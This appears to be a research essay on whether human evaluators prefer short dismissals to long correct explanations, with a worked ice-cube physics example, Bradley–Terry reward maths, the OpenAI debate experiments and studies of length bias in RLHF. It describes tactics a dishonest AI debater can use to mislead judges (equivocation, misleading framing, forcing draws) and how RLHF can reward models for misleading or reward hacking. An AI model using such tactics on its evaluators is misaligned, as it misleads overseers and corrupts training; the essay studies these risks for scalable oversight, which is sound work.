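# Do short rebuttals beat long correct explanations before human evaluators?

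## What the evaluator compares, and why it matters for AI

Human evaluators read what AI systems write and decide which answer, or which side of an argument, is better. Companies use these choices to train language models, and researchers who hope to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors also rely on them. Evaluators often cannot check everything they read, because they may lack the expertise and nearly always lack the time. A correct answer can need a long explanation that a reader could check step by step, while a rebuttal arguing that the explanation is wrong can fit on one line. Some rebuttals are right. The worry is about dismissals, which are short, confident rebuttals that give little or no checkable reason. If evaluators tend to side with dismissals, training on their choices will teach AI systems to write them.

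Whether evaluators do this is an open question, and the evidence points in more than one direction.

### Why people judge what they cannot fully check

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, sort tasks by whether a person can perform or judge them. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture. Other tasks are too hard for a person to perform but easy to judge, such as a backflip in a robot's body. In the hardest tasks, a person can neither produce the answer nor judge it, because the answer is too hard to understand or has a flaw too subtle to spot. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, an account of experiments at OpenAI in late 2019, compare this last situation to hiring a physicist. An employer who pays the physicist by how good the answers look to a layperson will get lazy and incorrect answers.

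Plenty of AI work is already hard to judge. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), OpenAI released eleven AI-generated mathematics preprints, each claiming progress on a central problem, and its internal review missed a nontrivial mistake in every one. OSVerify, an AI system for refereeing papers, found the mistakes and experts confirmed them, though the main conclusions survived revision. More ordinary work is also hard to judge. For *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, experts compared unlabelled pieces of work from their own occupations. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the experts still agreed with one another only 71% of the time. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos, including some assessments in which researchers had planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors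 and objected to 10% of the correct outputs.

The usual way to collect human judgements is the pairwise preference: an evaluator sees two candidate answers and picks one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use many such picks to train a language model to produce answers that people prefer. People cannot rate every answer that the model tries out during training, so the developers first fit a reward model, a second model that learns from the recorded preferences to give any answer a score. Most reward models rest on a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

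P(evaluator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

and fitting means choosing the scores that make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains. Suppose that evaluators prefer a certain dismissal to a certain explanation 60 times in 100. A reward model that fits those choices scores the dismissal higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The formula has no separate term for truth. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards whatever scores well, so a habit of the evaluators, once it is regular enough to show up in the data, becomes something the model learns to satisfy.

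Frontier AI development still uses human preferences. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that crowd workers help improve its models through "preference selection", alongside safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

RLHF gives models an incentive to mislead, but how much it teaches them to do so is less clear. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported, from 150 hours of study with human evaluators under time limits, that RLHF made models more convincing without making them more correct. The experiment had serious faults. According to ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, the training code for a reading-comprehension task cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer held enough information to settle the question, and the reward model never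 saw the stories. When the model can't find the right answer and the reward model can't recognise it, training can teach little except how to sound right. When the critics fixed these faults and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting errors in the scoring) disappeared. However, they re-ran only one of the settings and did not repeat the human part of the study, and they accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

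Debate is one proposed remedy. Two AI systems argue against each other before a judge. In the simplest version, from Irving and colleagues, both systems see a question, each states an answer, they take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human decides which one gave the most true and useful information. One side's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The standard comparison is consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an answer unopposed. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had consultants argue for the wrong answer half the time, and they present this setup as a worst-case version of RLHF. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a user deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge in consultancy.

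Some experiments replace the human judge with an AI model, which is cheaper. Human and AI judges can behave quite differently, as the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) indicates, so a finding about one is weak evidence about the other.

### An ice cube with a bubble in it

Barnes and colleagues took many of their debate questions from the book *Thinking Physics*. In one of them, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside it floats in a glass of water. When the ice melts, does the water level fall, stay the same or rise?

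The water level stays the same when a floating ice cube melts. A floating object pushes aside its own weight in water (Archimedes' principle), and *Floating Ice* (University of Illinois, 2007) applies this to an ordinary ice cube. A 90 g cube pushes aside 90 g of water, which has a volume of 90 cm³. Melting does not change the weight, so the ice becomes 90 g of water, which exactly fills the space the cube had taken up below the surface.

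The bubble affects only how high the cube floats. Ice has a density of 0.917 g/cm³, so 90 g occupies about 98 cm³, of which 8 cm³ sticks out of the water. A 10 cm³ bubble brings the cube to 108 cm³, and 18 cm³ sticks out. The part below the surface is still 90 cm³, because the air adds almost no weight. Blinder (2013), in *Ice Cube Melting in Water*, tried the version without a bubble. The ice cube raised the water in a beaker from 175.0 to 194.5 ml, and the level held steady for the seven and a half minutes the ice took to melt.

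Now put an evaluator who has forgotten school physics in front of two texts. One is an explanation:

> The level stays the same. Floating ice pushes aside its own weight of water, so 90 g of ice pushes aside 90 g of water, or 90 cm³. When the ice melts, it becomes 90 g of water and fills exactly that space. The bubble makes the ice float higher, but its air weighs only about a hundredth of a gram, so its escape doesn't visibly change the level.

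The other is a dismissal:

> That is wrong: the air escapes when the ice melts, so the level obviously drops.

The evaluator can easily make a mistake here. When students in the University of Illinois' *Physics 101* course answered the question about an ordinary ice cube, 55% chose the most popular of the three options, so at least 45% got it wrong.

Some objections to the explanation have merit. On a physics forum, a reader of the book who posts as neorich objected that air has mass too, so a bubble in the ice displaces a little water, and the water level should fall slightly when the air escapes. This is correct but incomplete. Ten cubic centimetres of air weigh about 0.012 g and displace 0.012 cm³ of water, perhaps a quarter of a drop. The surrounding air also supports the exposed part of the cube very slightly, which has an effect of about the same size in the opposite direction. University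 of Illinois' *Ice Cube Floating in a Glass of Water* (2007) adds that the melting ice cools the water, which makes it shrink a bit, except below about 4 °C, where cooling makes it expand. None of these corrections justifies the dismissal, but each gives a critic something true to bring up, and answering it makes the explanation longer.

### Four asymmetries

The claim that the dismissal has an unfair advantage could mean that it takes less effort to write, that it is harder to check, that it is more persuasive, or that attacking is easier than defending. People often confuse these, and the ice cube example shows how some can be true without others.

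The dismissal takes less effort to write than the explanation, since it has 15 words rather than 74 and requires no physics. Between people this matters a good deal, because anyone who can produce nonsense quickly can wear out those who answer it. It probably matters less between AI systems, which can write either text in seconds, though the reader's time is still scarce.

That reader has to do the checking. The explanation takes longer to read, but the reader can check it in pieces: a principle to look up, two lines of arithmetic and a claim about the weight of air. The dismissal can't be checked this way. Its only stated fact, that the air escapes, is true, and the mistake is in the inference introduced by "so". To see the mistake, the evaluator has to solve the problem. The attention budget, the time or number of words an evaluator can spend on one judgement, may also be tight. Barnes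 and colleagues aimed for judges to decide within 10 minutes and eventually limited each argument to 250 characters; the explanation above is about 360 characters long.

A vague wrong argument can be even worse. In one of their debates, about an iceberg with an air bubble, a debater argued that the iceberg sinks lower as the air escapes, so its displacement increases and the water spills over. "Its displacement" might mean the water pushed aside by the ice alone, which does increase, or by the ice and the trapped air together, which does not. The debater could switch between the two meanings depending on which step was attacked, and the honest side could not reliably explain this in the space available. But checking does not always take so much effort. A commenter quoted in the blog post *bullshit asymmetry principle* (2019) objects to Brandolini's law, the saying that refuting nonsense takes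 far more effort than producing it, because mathematicians need very little time to refute obviously wrong proofs.

A text's persuasive effect is how far it moves the evaluator's choice. An error that takes ten seconds to check can still persuade an evaluator who doesn't check it. True statements can also mislead. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that the framing of truthful evidence can shape how a judge interprets it, and "the air escapes" is a small example. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a person labelling preference data may favour a longer response because it appears more helpful, and may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. A preference for length would help the explanation about the ice cube, but a preference for confidence would help the dismissal, so it is hard to predict which will be more persuasive.

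The remaining factor is whether a debater attacks or defends. In Barnes and colleagues' own debates, things seemed to go worse when the dishonest debater laid out a compelling case and the honest one could only attack it than when the honest debater was the one building a case. This was an impression, and they give no numbers for it, but it suggests that attacking is not an advantage in itself, even though an attacker needs to find only one hole and a defender must get every step right. In response, they had both debaters argue at the same time, build a case and attack the other's. A debater's role also has nothing to do with honesty. AI critics, whose task is to find fault with another's answer, have helped human evaluators find flaws in summaries and code, but they also invent problems, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work.

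### What a fair test would have to vary

The explanation and the dismissal differ in length, confidence, correctness and role. If an experimenter showed people only this pair and most chose the dismissal, the experimenter would not know why. These properties can vary independently, and the missing combinations are easy to write.

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Short | The meltwater fits exactly into the space the ice took up below the surface, so the level stays the same. | The air escapes, so the level drops. |
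| Long | The worked solution with 90 g of ice | A step-by-step argument that the ice sinks lower as the air escapes, displaces more water and makes the glass overflow |

Adding either "obviously" or "I think, though I am not sure" to each of the four gives eight texts. Using each text once as the opening answer and once as the rebuttal gives sixteen combinations.

*Thinking Physics* also asks about an iceberg with an iron railway spike frozen into it, and in that case the level does drop. In the glass, the equivalent is to replace the bubble with an iron nail of 7.9 g and 1 cm³. The cube now weighs 97.9 g and pushes aside 97.9 cm³ of water. After melting, there are 90 cm³ of new water and a nail on the bottom that takes up 1 cm³, so the level drops by the equivalent of 6.9 cm³. The same answer, "The level obviously drops", is now correct, so an evaluator who judges it by how it sounds will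 be right about the nail and wrong about the bubble.

Varying length and correctness independently also keeps an experimenter from mistaking plain error for a preference for brevity. If the short wrong text beats the long correct one 40% of the time, and the long wrong text also beats the short correct one 40% of the time, the evaluators make many mistakes, but length doesn't affect their choices. If the figures are instead 60% and 20%, the average error is still 40%, but the evaluators choose the shorter text 60% of the time in the first comparison and 80% in the second, so they prefer brevity. An experiment with only the first comparison could not distinguish that preference from, say, a tendency to believe the particular mistake about escaping air.

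Experiments control only some of these factors. Michael and colleagues gave the lone consultant twice the character limit of each debater, so that judges could see the same total amount of argument per round in both conditions. This removes one difference between debate and consultancy, but it does not show what would happen if one debater wrote three lines and the other thirty.

There are three main views about which side would win. The first is that short rebuttals win, because a dismissal takes almost no effort to make and a great deal to answer. The second is that longer explanations win, because evaluators are prone to length bias, a preference for longer text beyond what its quality justifies. The third is that the truth wins once the two sides have narrowed their dispute to a single point that the judge can check. This last view depends on a claim by Irving and colleagues that lying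 is harder than refuting a lie.

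## The case that the short dismissal wins

In January 2013 the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini proposed a rule that refuting bullshit takes about ten times as much energy as producing it. According to the blog post *bullshit asymmetry principle*, he had just read Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, a book about quick and careful judgement, and was watching the journalist Marco Travaglio and the former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi attack each other on a talk show. The rule became popular as Brandolini's law after someone tweeted a photograph of a talk he gave in May 2014.

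The French economist Frédéric Bastiat made a version of this complaint long before the law existed. He wrote in 1845 that opponents could state a half-truth in a few words, while showing that it was incomplete took long, dry essays. His version is more relevant to human evaluators than the law is, because it concerns the length of the reply as well as the work behind it.

Brandolini's factor of ten was not measured. Effectiviology's *Brandolini's Law* describes the law as a general observation that is sometimes wrong, and favors a weaker version in which bullshit often takes more energy to refute than to create. In individual cases, the ratio can be much higher than ten to one. Jeff Yates, a journalist at Radio-Canada, spent three days checking a video about COVID-19 that took its maker 15 minutes to produce. Assuming eight-hour days, the checking took nearly a hundred times as long.

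Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this ratio for AI systems in *VEX-Bench*. Seven AI models wrote false or misleading news articles, and an AI agent with web search checked the claims. Writing an article cost 1.45 US cents on average and checking it cost 17.86 cents, 12.4 times as much. The ratio ranged from 3.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most expensive model to write with, to 169 for Grok 4.1 Fast, the cheapest.

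The ratio of 12.4 is so close to Brandolini's ten partly by luck. Checking an article cost between 15 and 22 cents whichever model had written it, so the ratio depends mostly on how much the article cost to write. Web searches, at 2.5 cents each, made up almost two-thirds of the checking cost, and without them the ratio falls to 4.4. Huang and colleagues also give no price for checking true articles. An agent would presumably have to look up the claims in those too, and if that also costs about 18 cents, checking is expensive whether or not the article is true.

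All of this concerns effort and leaves open whether anyone believed the false claim, or kept believing it after reading the refutation. Yates's three days of work may have convinced everybody who read the result. The University of Sydney (2022) treats the time needed to correct a lie and how fast the lie spreads as separate advantages, and *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) adds that a correction can't help a person who never sees it.

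An evaluator comparing two AI answers sees both, which removes some of these problems, but the evaluator's attention is still limited. If a refutation takes ten minutes to read and the evaluator has two, the evaluator will miss most of it. Brandolini's law therefore bears on persuasion indirectly, because a good reply takes effort to read as well as to write. A reader who can't make that effort has to judge by something other than the reasoning.

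### The Gish gallop

A debater who makes many false claims in a row can multiply the difference in effort between making a claim and refuting it. Scott (1994), in *Debates and the Globetrotters*, named this tactic the Gish gallop, after Duane Gish, a biochemist at the Institute for Creation Research who debated scientists about evolution. In the usual format, a creationist could speak for 45 minutes or an hour without interruption.

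One of Scott's examples is the creationist argument that evolution did not happen because the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould said the fossil record does not support gradual evolution. Gould was talking about how fast species change, not whether they do. The creationist can make this argument in one sentence, but the scientist has to explain to an audience that may know very little biology what Gould meant, why the conclusion doesn't follow, and why a famous scientist's word would not settle the matter anyway.

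If a speaker makes two claims a minute for 45 minutes, and each takes ten times as long to refute as to state, an opponent with equal time can answer only nine of the 90. More generally, if refuting takes k times as long as asserting, the opponent can answer one claim in k. Scott called the effect on listeners the "Yeah, but..." syndrome. They accept that the creationist was wrong about intermediate fossils and radiometric dating, but they wonder why the scientist never answered the point about polonium halos (tiny marks in rock that creationists cite as evidence for a sudden creation).

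The claims in a gallop don't have to be false. NCSE, the science-education group Scott used to direct, reports that she defined the gallop to the Los Angeles Times in 2023 as putting out more information, "accurate or not", than the opponent can refute in the time available.

The creationism debates are weak evidence about persuasion. Scott judged from long experience that scientists usually lost them, but she also described churches bringing in supporters by the busload, and such an audience might have cheered for its own side whatever the format. Trott (1994) also mentions a sympathetic audience in *Debating the ICR's Duane Gish*, an account of one debate at which Gish was "extraordinarily successful". A gallop is also long overall, because the speaker fills all the available time with short claims. A written gallop would be a long list of objections, so it could benefit from any preference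 evaluators have for longer text.

The format also matters. Scott did not object to radio, where she could stop an opponent and ask what followed from a claim. For live debates, she recommended one narrow topic at a time, with ten minutes for one side, five for the reply and two for a response. She said the Institute for Creation Research always refused this format.

### An explanation with twenty steps

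Even against a single objection, a long explanation has a weakness, because every step is a chance for the reader to get lost. The following model is an illustration and not a finding. Suppose that an explanation has n steps, and that the evaluator follows each of them with probability p, whatever happened at the other steps. Then

P(evaluator follows every step) = p^n

If an evaluator has a 95% chance of following each step, independently of the others, the chance of following all 20 steps of an explanation is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Even an evaluator who is very good at following single steps will therefore fail to follow the whole explanation almost two times in three.

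| Steps | p = 0.95 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| 40 | 0.13 | 0.67 |

A dismissal needs to cast doubt on only one step of an explanation. If an evaluator has a 0.95 chance of accepting each of twenty steps, independently, the chance of accepting all of them is 0.36. Lowering the chance for one step to 0.5 reduces that to 0.19. The critic can also pick whichever step looks weakest.

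In the model, doubt counts against the explainer, so an evaluator who gets lost picks the dismissal. The result depends heavily on this assumption. If lost evaluators tossed a coin instead, the explanation would win the 36% of cases in which the evaluator follows it and half of the remaining 64%, for a total of 68%. For the dismissal to win more than half the time, lost evaluators would have to side with it more than about 78% of the time. Experiments would be needed to show whether a confident tone or an easy sentence sways them.

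Debate rules can also put the burden of proof on the critic. Under the rules Barnes and colleagues used at OpenAI, an argument stands if the opponent can't show a flaw in it. This protects a long correct explanation from vague doubts, though it also helps a debater whose argument is wrong but too large for anyone to refute.

The steps are unlikely to be independent, either. A reader who accepts that floating ice pushes aside its own weight of water will probably follow the rest of the ice cube explanation, but one who doesn't will be lost from the start. Readers also differ. If half of them follow every step and the other half follow each step with probability 0.9, the average is still 0.95 per step, but 56% of readers get through all twenty steps.

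An explanation can also offer two separate routes to the same answer. If the evaluator has a 0.36 chance of following each, the chance of following at least one is 0.59. For the ice cube, one route is to apply Archimedes' principle and another is to melt the cube in a glass of water and watch the level.

The same arithmetic applies to a long argument that is wrong, and a critic who questions one step of it may be doing what the evaluator needs.

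### The OpenAI debates of 2019

Barnes and colleagues spent the second half of 2019 studying how human judges cope with such arguments. The debaters were people standing in for future AI systems. One defended the correct answer to a physics question and had to be honest, while the other defended a clearly worse answer. A judge who understood less physics than the debaters then had to pick the correct answer. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most 10 minutes. It chose such a high target because it wanted a format that gives honesty a clear and systematic advantage, not just a slight one.

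In the earliest version, the debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, and workers hired through the website Mechanical Turk read the transcripts. Barnes and colleagues planned to compare these workers' accuracy with that of people who had seen no arguments and people who had seen a single explanation of either the correct or an incorrect answer. The comparison with single explanations would have been very useful here, but they dropped the plan, partly because the workers tended to rush. They then brought in very smart, motivated judges who could interact with the debaters and spent about an hour on the task, but the debates still did not work reliably. They give no success rates, so it is unclear how far short of 90% the judges fell.

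The hour is evidence against limited attention as the full explanation. It is six times the target, and it should have helped a lot if judges had only been short of time. Beth Barnes gave a different explanation in an interview with Filan (2021). She compared judging to listening to two physicists argue about a problem you don't understand at all, each claiming that the other has made a mistake. Reading closely won't help much, because only the debaters know which of the claimed mistakes is real and worth pursuing.

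A dishonest debater may only need to force a draw, not persuade the judge. Barnes told Filan that the team worried about forced draws as much as about dishonest wins, since a method that keeps ending in draws is useless. In training, a judge who picks at random rewards the false answer as often as the true one.

Debate is supposed to prevent this by narrowing the dispute. The honest debater attacks the flawed part of the argument, then the flawed part of the opponent's defence, and so on until the remaining claim is simple enough for the judge to see that it is wrong. In the free-text debates, Barnes and colleagues found that the dishonest debater could often avoid this. In one exchange about icebergs, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The other debater did not want to answer, so they pretended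 not to understand "varying" and asked a question of their own. Judges found it hard to keep track of which questions were still open, and in many debates the two sides just repeated slightly different versions of their best point.

A dishonest debater could also control the framing by breaking the problem down in the wrong way and then making claims that are individually true. On the ice cube, they might argue that the bubble takes up space under the water, that the air leaves when the ice melts, and that something which used to take up space has therefore gone. For a bubble low in the cube, all of this is true, and it seems to follow that the water level drops. The honest debater has no false statement to point to, so they have to get the judge to consider how much the cube weighs instead of what is inside it. This asks much more of the judge than checking a single sentence. Trott noticed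 something similar about Gish, whose success he attributed partly to his ability to control the terms of the debate.

Barnes did not conclude from this that debate is hopeless. She told Filan that the dismal quality of political debate had once put her off the idea, but she had come to think that people had never tried very hard to design debates that favour the truth.

### One phrase, two meanings

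More rigid formats exposed another problem. The team tried making debaters commit to specific claims and address one part of the argument per round, but 250 characters left very little room to define a claim precisely. The debater who switched between two meanings of an iceberg's "displacement" was exploiting that limit.

The ice cube's numbers show how the trick works. The cube weighs 90 g, so 90 cm³ of it is always below the surface. If the 10 cm³ bubble sits low in the cube, that volume is 80 cm³ of ice and 10 cm³ of air. If the air then escapes and water fills the hole, the ice sinks a little, and the 90 cm³ below the surface is all ice.

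| Meaning of "the cube's displacement" | Before | After | Does it increase? | Would an increase raise the water level? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ice alone | 80 cm³ | 90 cm³ | Yes | No |
| The ice and the trapped air | 90 cm³ | 90 cm³ | No | Yes |

The dishonest debater argues that the displacement increases and therefore the water rises. No single meaning of "the displacement" makes both steps true, so the debater uses it to mean what the ice alone displaces when defending the first step, and what everything below the surface displaces when defending the second. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a safer one when challenged. A judge who sees the phrase in only one of the two steps has no reason to notice the switch.

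One reply that Barnes and colleagues suggest for exposing the switch takes about 220 characters, nearly a debater's whole allowance. The judge can't simply punish ambiguity, because honest debaters are ambiguous at this length too. "The iceberg" may or may not include the air, and even "weight" has two reasonable meanings, which differ slightly because air holds the iceberg up a little. The team expected much worse trouble with concepts less familiar than volume and displacement, and later let debaters cross-examine each other as a remedy.

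A one-line dismissal benefits from the same vagueness. A critic who writes that the level obviously drops because the air escapes has not said why the escaping air would matter. They might be thinking of the space the bubble took up, or of the weight of the air. If the explainer answers one of these, the critic can still claim to have meant the other.

However, both sides in the OpenAI debates worked under the same character limits, so the debates did not compare short texts with long ones. The dishonest debaters mostly succeeded by building misleading cases rather than by dismissing good ones. The debates are good evidence that tight limits hurt debaters who need to be precise, and that honest debaters usually need to be. They are much weaker evidence that people shown both a three-line dismissal and a thirty-line explanation prefer the dismissal.

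### Attack and defence

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, raised a related worry with the OpenAI team, that attacking and defending may not be equally easy, as is known to happen in policy debate. There, an affirmative team proposes a policy and a negative team opposes it. According to MSDL's *Policy Debate*, the affirmative generally has to show that the present situation is harmful, that existing policies are inherently at odds with its plan, and that the plan would solve the problem. The negative can challenge any of the three. As in the twenty-step model, if a judge accepts each point with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the affirmative establishes all three 51% of the time.

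Figures on who wins are scarce. According to Debate Central, a University of Vermont website for debaters, opposition teams win about 60% of the time in parliamentary debate, a different format in which a "government" team speaks for the motion. The figure is rough and undated, but it suggests a moderate advantage for the attacker. Brevity can't be the cause, since neither team gains time by saying less.

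Honest debaters can use this advantage too. Scott advised scientists who insisted on debating creationists to attack the idea of a global flood and a young Earth, so that the creationist would have to do the explaining. Scott told them not to bother defending evolution, which the audience could read about in any library.

Barnes and colleagues had the impression that honest debaters did worse when they could only attack. The judges' different jobs can explain the apparent conflict with policy debate. A policy debate judge can vote for the negative, and so for the status quo, simply because the affirmative has failed to prove its case, but a judge of the ice cube question has to choose an answer. Without a better answer to choose, a judge who has just heard a neat story about escaping air may keep believing it despite having doubts.

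If that is right, a critic who writes only "that is wrong" should do worse than one who also offers a simple alternative. The dismissal of the ice cube explanation offers one, which is that the level drops because the air escapes. The argument is bad, but it gives the judge an answer to choose and a one-sentence reason for it.

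## The case that the longer text wins

Language models trained on human preferences have usually written too much, which is the opposite of the problem Brandolini's law suggests. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), an early study of length in RLHF, found that longer answers accounted for most of the gain in reward in several training runs. A reward based on length alone reproduced most of the benefit of RLHF, as measured by an AI judge.

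If evaluators simply preferred the longer text, the 74-word explanation of the ice cube would always beat the 15-word dismissal. More recent evidence suggests that people's preference for length is fairly weak and that they sometimes dislike extra text. Extra length often raises reward models' scores more than people's ratings, and training on those scores can make answers much longer.

### Adding length to the preference formula

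Splitting each score in the Bradley–Terry formula into a part for quality and a part for length shows what length does:

P(A beats B) = σ(q_A − q_B + λ ln(len_A/len_B))

Here σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), q_A and q_B measure how good the evaluator finds each answer apart from its length, and λ is the weight the evaluator gives to length. Length makes no difference if λ is zero, and the evaluator prefers the shorter text if λ is negative.

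Suppose A leads by 0.5 in quality. At equal length, A wins 62% of the time. If B is twice as long and λ is 0.7, the length term is 0.7 × ln(1/2), or about −0.49. This almost cancels A's lead, so A wins about 50% of the time. If B is five times as long, A wins only 35% of the time.

With the same λ, the ice cube explanation would beat an equally appealing dismissal 75% of the time, because it is about five times as long. With a λ of 0.1, it would win 54% of the time. So the size of λ matters a good deal, as does whether it is the same for people and AI judges.

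A logarithmic length term makes the step from 50 to 100 words count as much as the step from 500 to 1,000. In *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead use a term proportional to the difference in length, so the second step counts ten times as much as the first. They include this term when they fit reward models, to keep a preference for length out of the scores.

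λ is hard to measure because good answers are often longer for good reasons. If evaluators choose the longer of two answers 60% of the time, they may be giving weight to length itself, or the longer answers may just be better. Researchers can try to separate the two statistically, by comparing answers that are similar in other ways, or they can change the length of an answer and leave its content alone.

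### What people prefer

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, analysed HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset of about 170,000 response pairs in which people marked the one they preferred. The preferred responses were only 2.87 words longer on average, and in most pairs the lengths hardly differed. The small average may hide stronger preferences for longer and shorter responses that cancel out, since the dataset mixes ordinary requests with attempts to get harmful answers, and a long answer to a harmful request may be worse than a short one.

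A different dataset shows a clearer preference for longer answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses ratings that 1,396 people gave in late 2023 to answers from 21 AI models. Each person saw up to four answers to the same prompt and rated them from 1 to 100. Of the twelve features measured, length had the strongest link with the ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, after adjustment for the other features and for which model wrote it. This effect is modest, since the best and worst answers to a prompt were typically 52 points apart. The effect fell to 1.84 points when people compared two answers from the same model.

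Half of these answers had 57 words or fewer, so many people may have wanted more because they had been given so little. This fits their comments, in which an automated search found requests for longer or more detailed answers from 24% of participants and for shorter ones from 7%. The search missed many indirect requests of both kinds. People who asked for shorter answers in one conversation also gave length less weight in their other conversations, so λ probably varies from person to person.

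Experts can also lean towards the longer text. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), Yang, Chen and colleagues prompted an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write pieces of legal work at three levels of quality, then recruited 51 lawyers to compare them. The lawyers chose the work meant to be better 66.9% of the time, but that work was also mostly longer. The researchers therefore rewrote the weaker pieces to reverse which one in each pair was longer, and returning lawyers judged 300 of the new pairs.

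About 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length, assuming that being longer helps the better piece as much as being shorter hurts it. Applying that share to the overall figure implies that they would have picked the better work only about 56% of the time if the two pieces had been equally long. Yang and colleagues caution that this isn't necessarily bias, because good legal work often has to cover exceptions and fine distinctions. But the median comparison took less than two minutes, and they suggest that the lawyers may have saved time with shortcuts such as favouring the longer document. Two minutes isn't enough to check much legal reasoning, though it is plenty to see which document is longer.

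People seem to like padding much less when they can compare it with the original. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had an AI model make answers longer without changing anything else. Three people then compared the short and padded answers in each of 100 pairs. Among the 89 pairs with a clear majority, the majority preferred the padded answer only 33.7% of the time. If padding left the quality unchanged, λ was negative for these evaluators.

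In a randomised trial at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2022, participants rated reviews of submitted papers higher when the reviews were padded. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, who report the trial in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2025), made much longer versions of the reviews by adding text that contained no useful information. Some participants evaluated the originals and others the padded versions. On a seven-point scale of quality, the padded reviews scored 4.29 on average and the originals 3.73.

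The participants in this trial were used to reading reviews, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the result. A better explanation may be that they saw only one version. Padding is easy to recognise next to the concise text, but without that comparison the reader has to work out how much of a long review was necessary. An evaluator who compares an explanation with a dismissal doesn't see a shorter version of the explanation either, so the trial may be the better guide to how padding would affect a dispute. It is also one of the few experiments on the length of criticism, since a review largely says what is wrong with a paper. However, the participants rated the quality of the reviews and did not have to decide whether the reviewer or the author was right.

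Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured belief more directly in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025). Participants read an AI model's answer and explanation, then estimated how likely the answer was to be correct. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate, and did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. This supports the idea that a long explanation persuades whether or not it is correct, though nobody in the experiment argued against the explanation.

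### How a weak preference can produce long answers

Reward models don't always share people's preferences. When Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models on their padded pairs, the models preferred the padded answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. Something in the data or training other than people choosing longer answers must have contributed to this gap, because in a sample of 2,500 training examples, the link between length and people's choices was about the same as in the padded pairs.

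AI judges without this kind of training can also favour longer answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), AI judges ranked answers to medical questions, and an answer twice as long as another placed 1.31 ranks better on average. In a set of longer medical conversations, the advantage reached three ranks. These figures adjust for which model wrote the answer, but longer answers may still have contained more useful advice.

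Reinforcement learning can then make a small preference much larger. Besides rewarding high scores, standard RLHF penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. If training runs to its optimum, the result is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

where β is the strength of that penalty. If the reward contains the term λ ln(length), each answer's probability is multiplied by its length to the power λ/β. Take a λ of only 0.1, so that an answer twice as long as an equally good rival wins 52% of the time. With a β of 0.02, the exponent is 5, and training makes the longer answer 2^5, or 32, times as likely relative to the shorter one as it was before.

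This calculation is an illustration, and real training usually stops before the optimum. The same exponent also magnifies a preference for quality, so in principle better answers gain as well. But a model can usually double an answer's length more easily than it can improve its quality, so even a weak reward for length can lead to longer answers.

In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) measured how much longer a small language model's answers became during training. They first trained the model on 10,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset. In four further rounds, the model wrote new answers, an AI system chose between them, and the model learned from those choices. The win rates below come from an AI judge that compared the model's answers with GPT-4's, and they are statistically adjusted for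 length.

| Training | Average answer, in characters | Adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 901 | 7.6% |
| After the first comparisons | 1,409 | 9.9% |
| Four more rounds, with a separate reward model choosing | 1,709 | 13.1% |
| Four more rounds, with the model's own preferences choosing | 2,412 | 14.2% |
| Four more rounds, with Kim and colleagues' method | 1,187 | 15.2% |

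The answers became up to 2.7 times as long. They seem to have improved as well, so the extra text was probably not all padding. But much of it was unnecessary, because Kim and colleagues' method did slightly better with answers half as long as the longest. The method estimates which qualities the original comparisons rewarded, such as clarity or conciseness, and instructs the model to aim for the same mix in later rounds.

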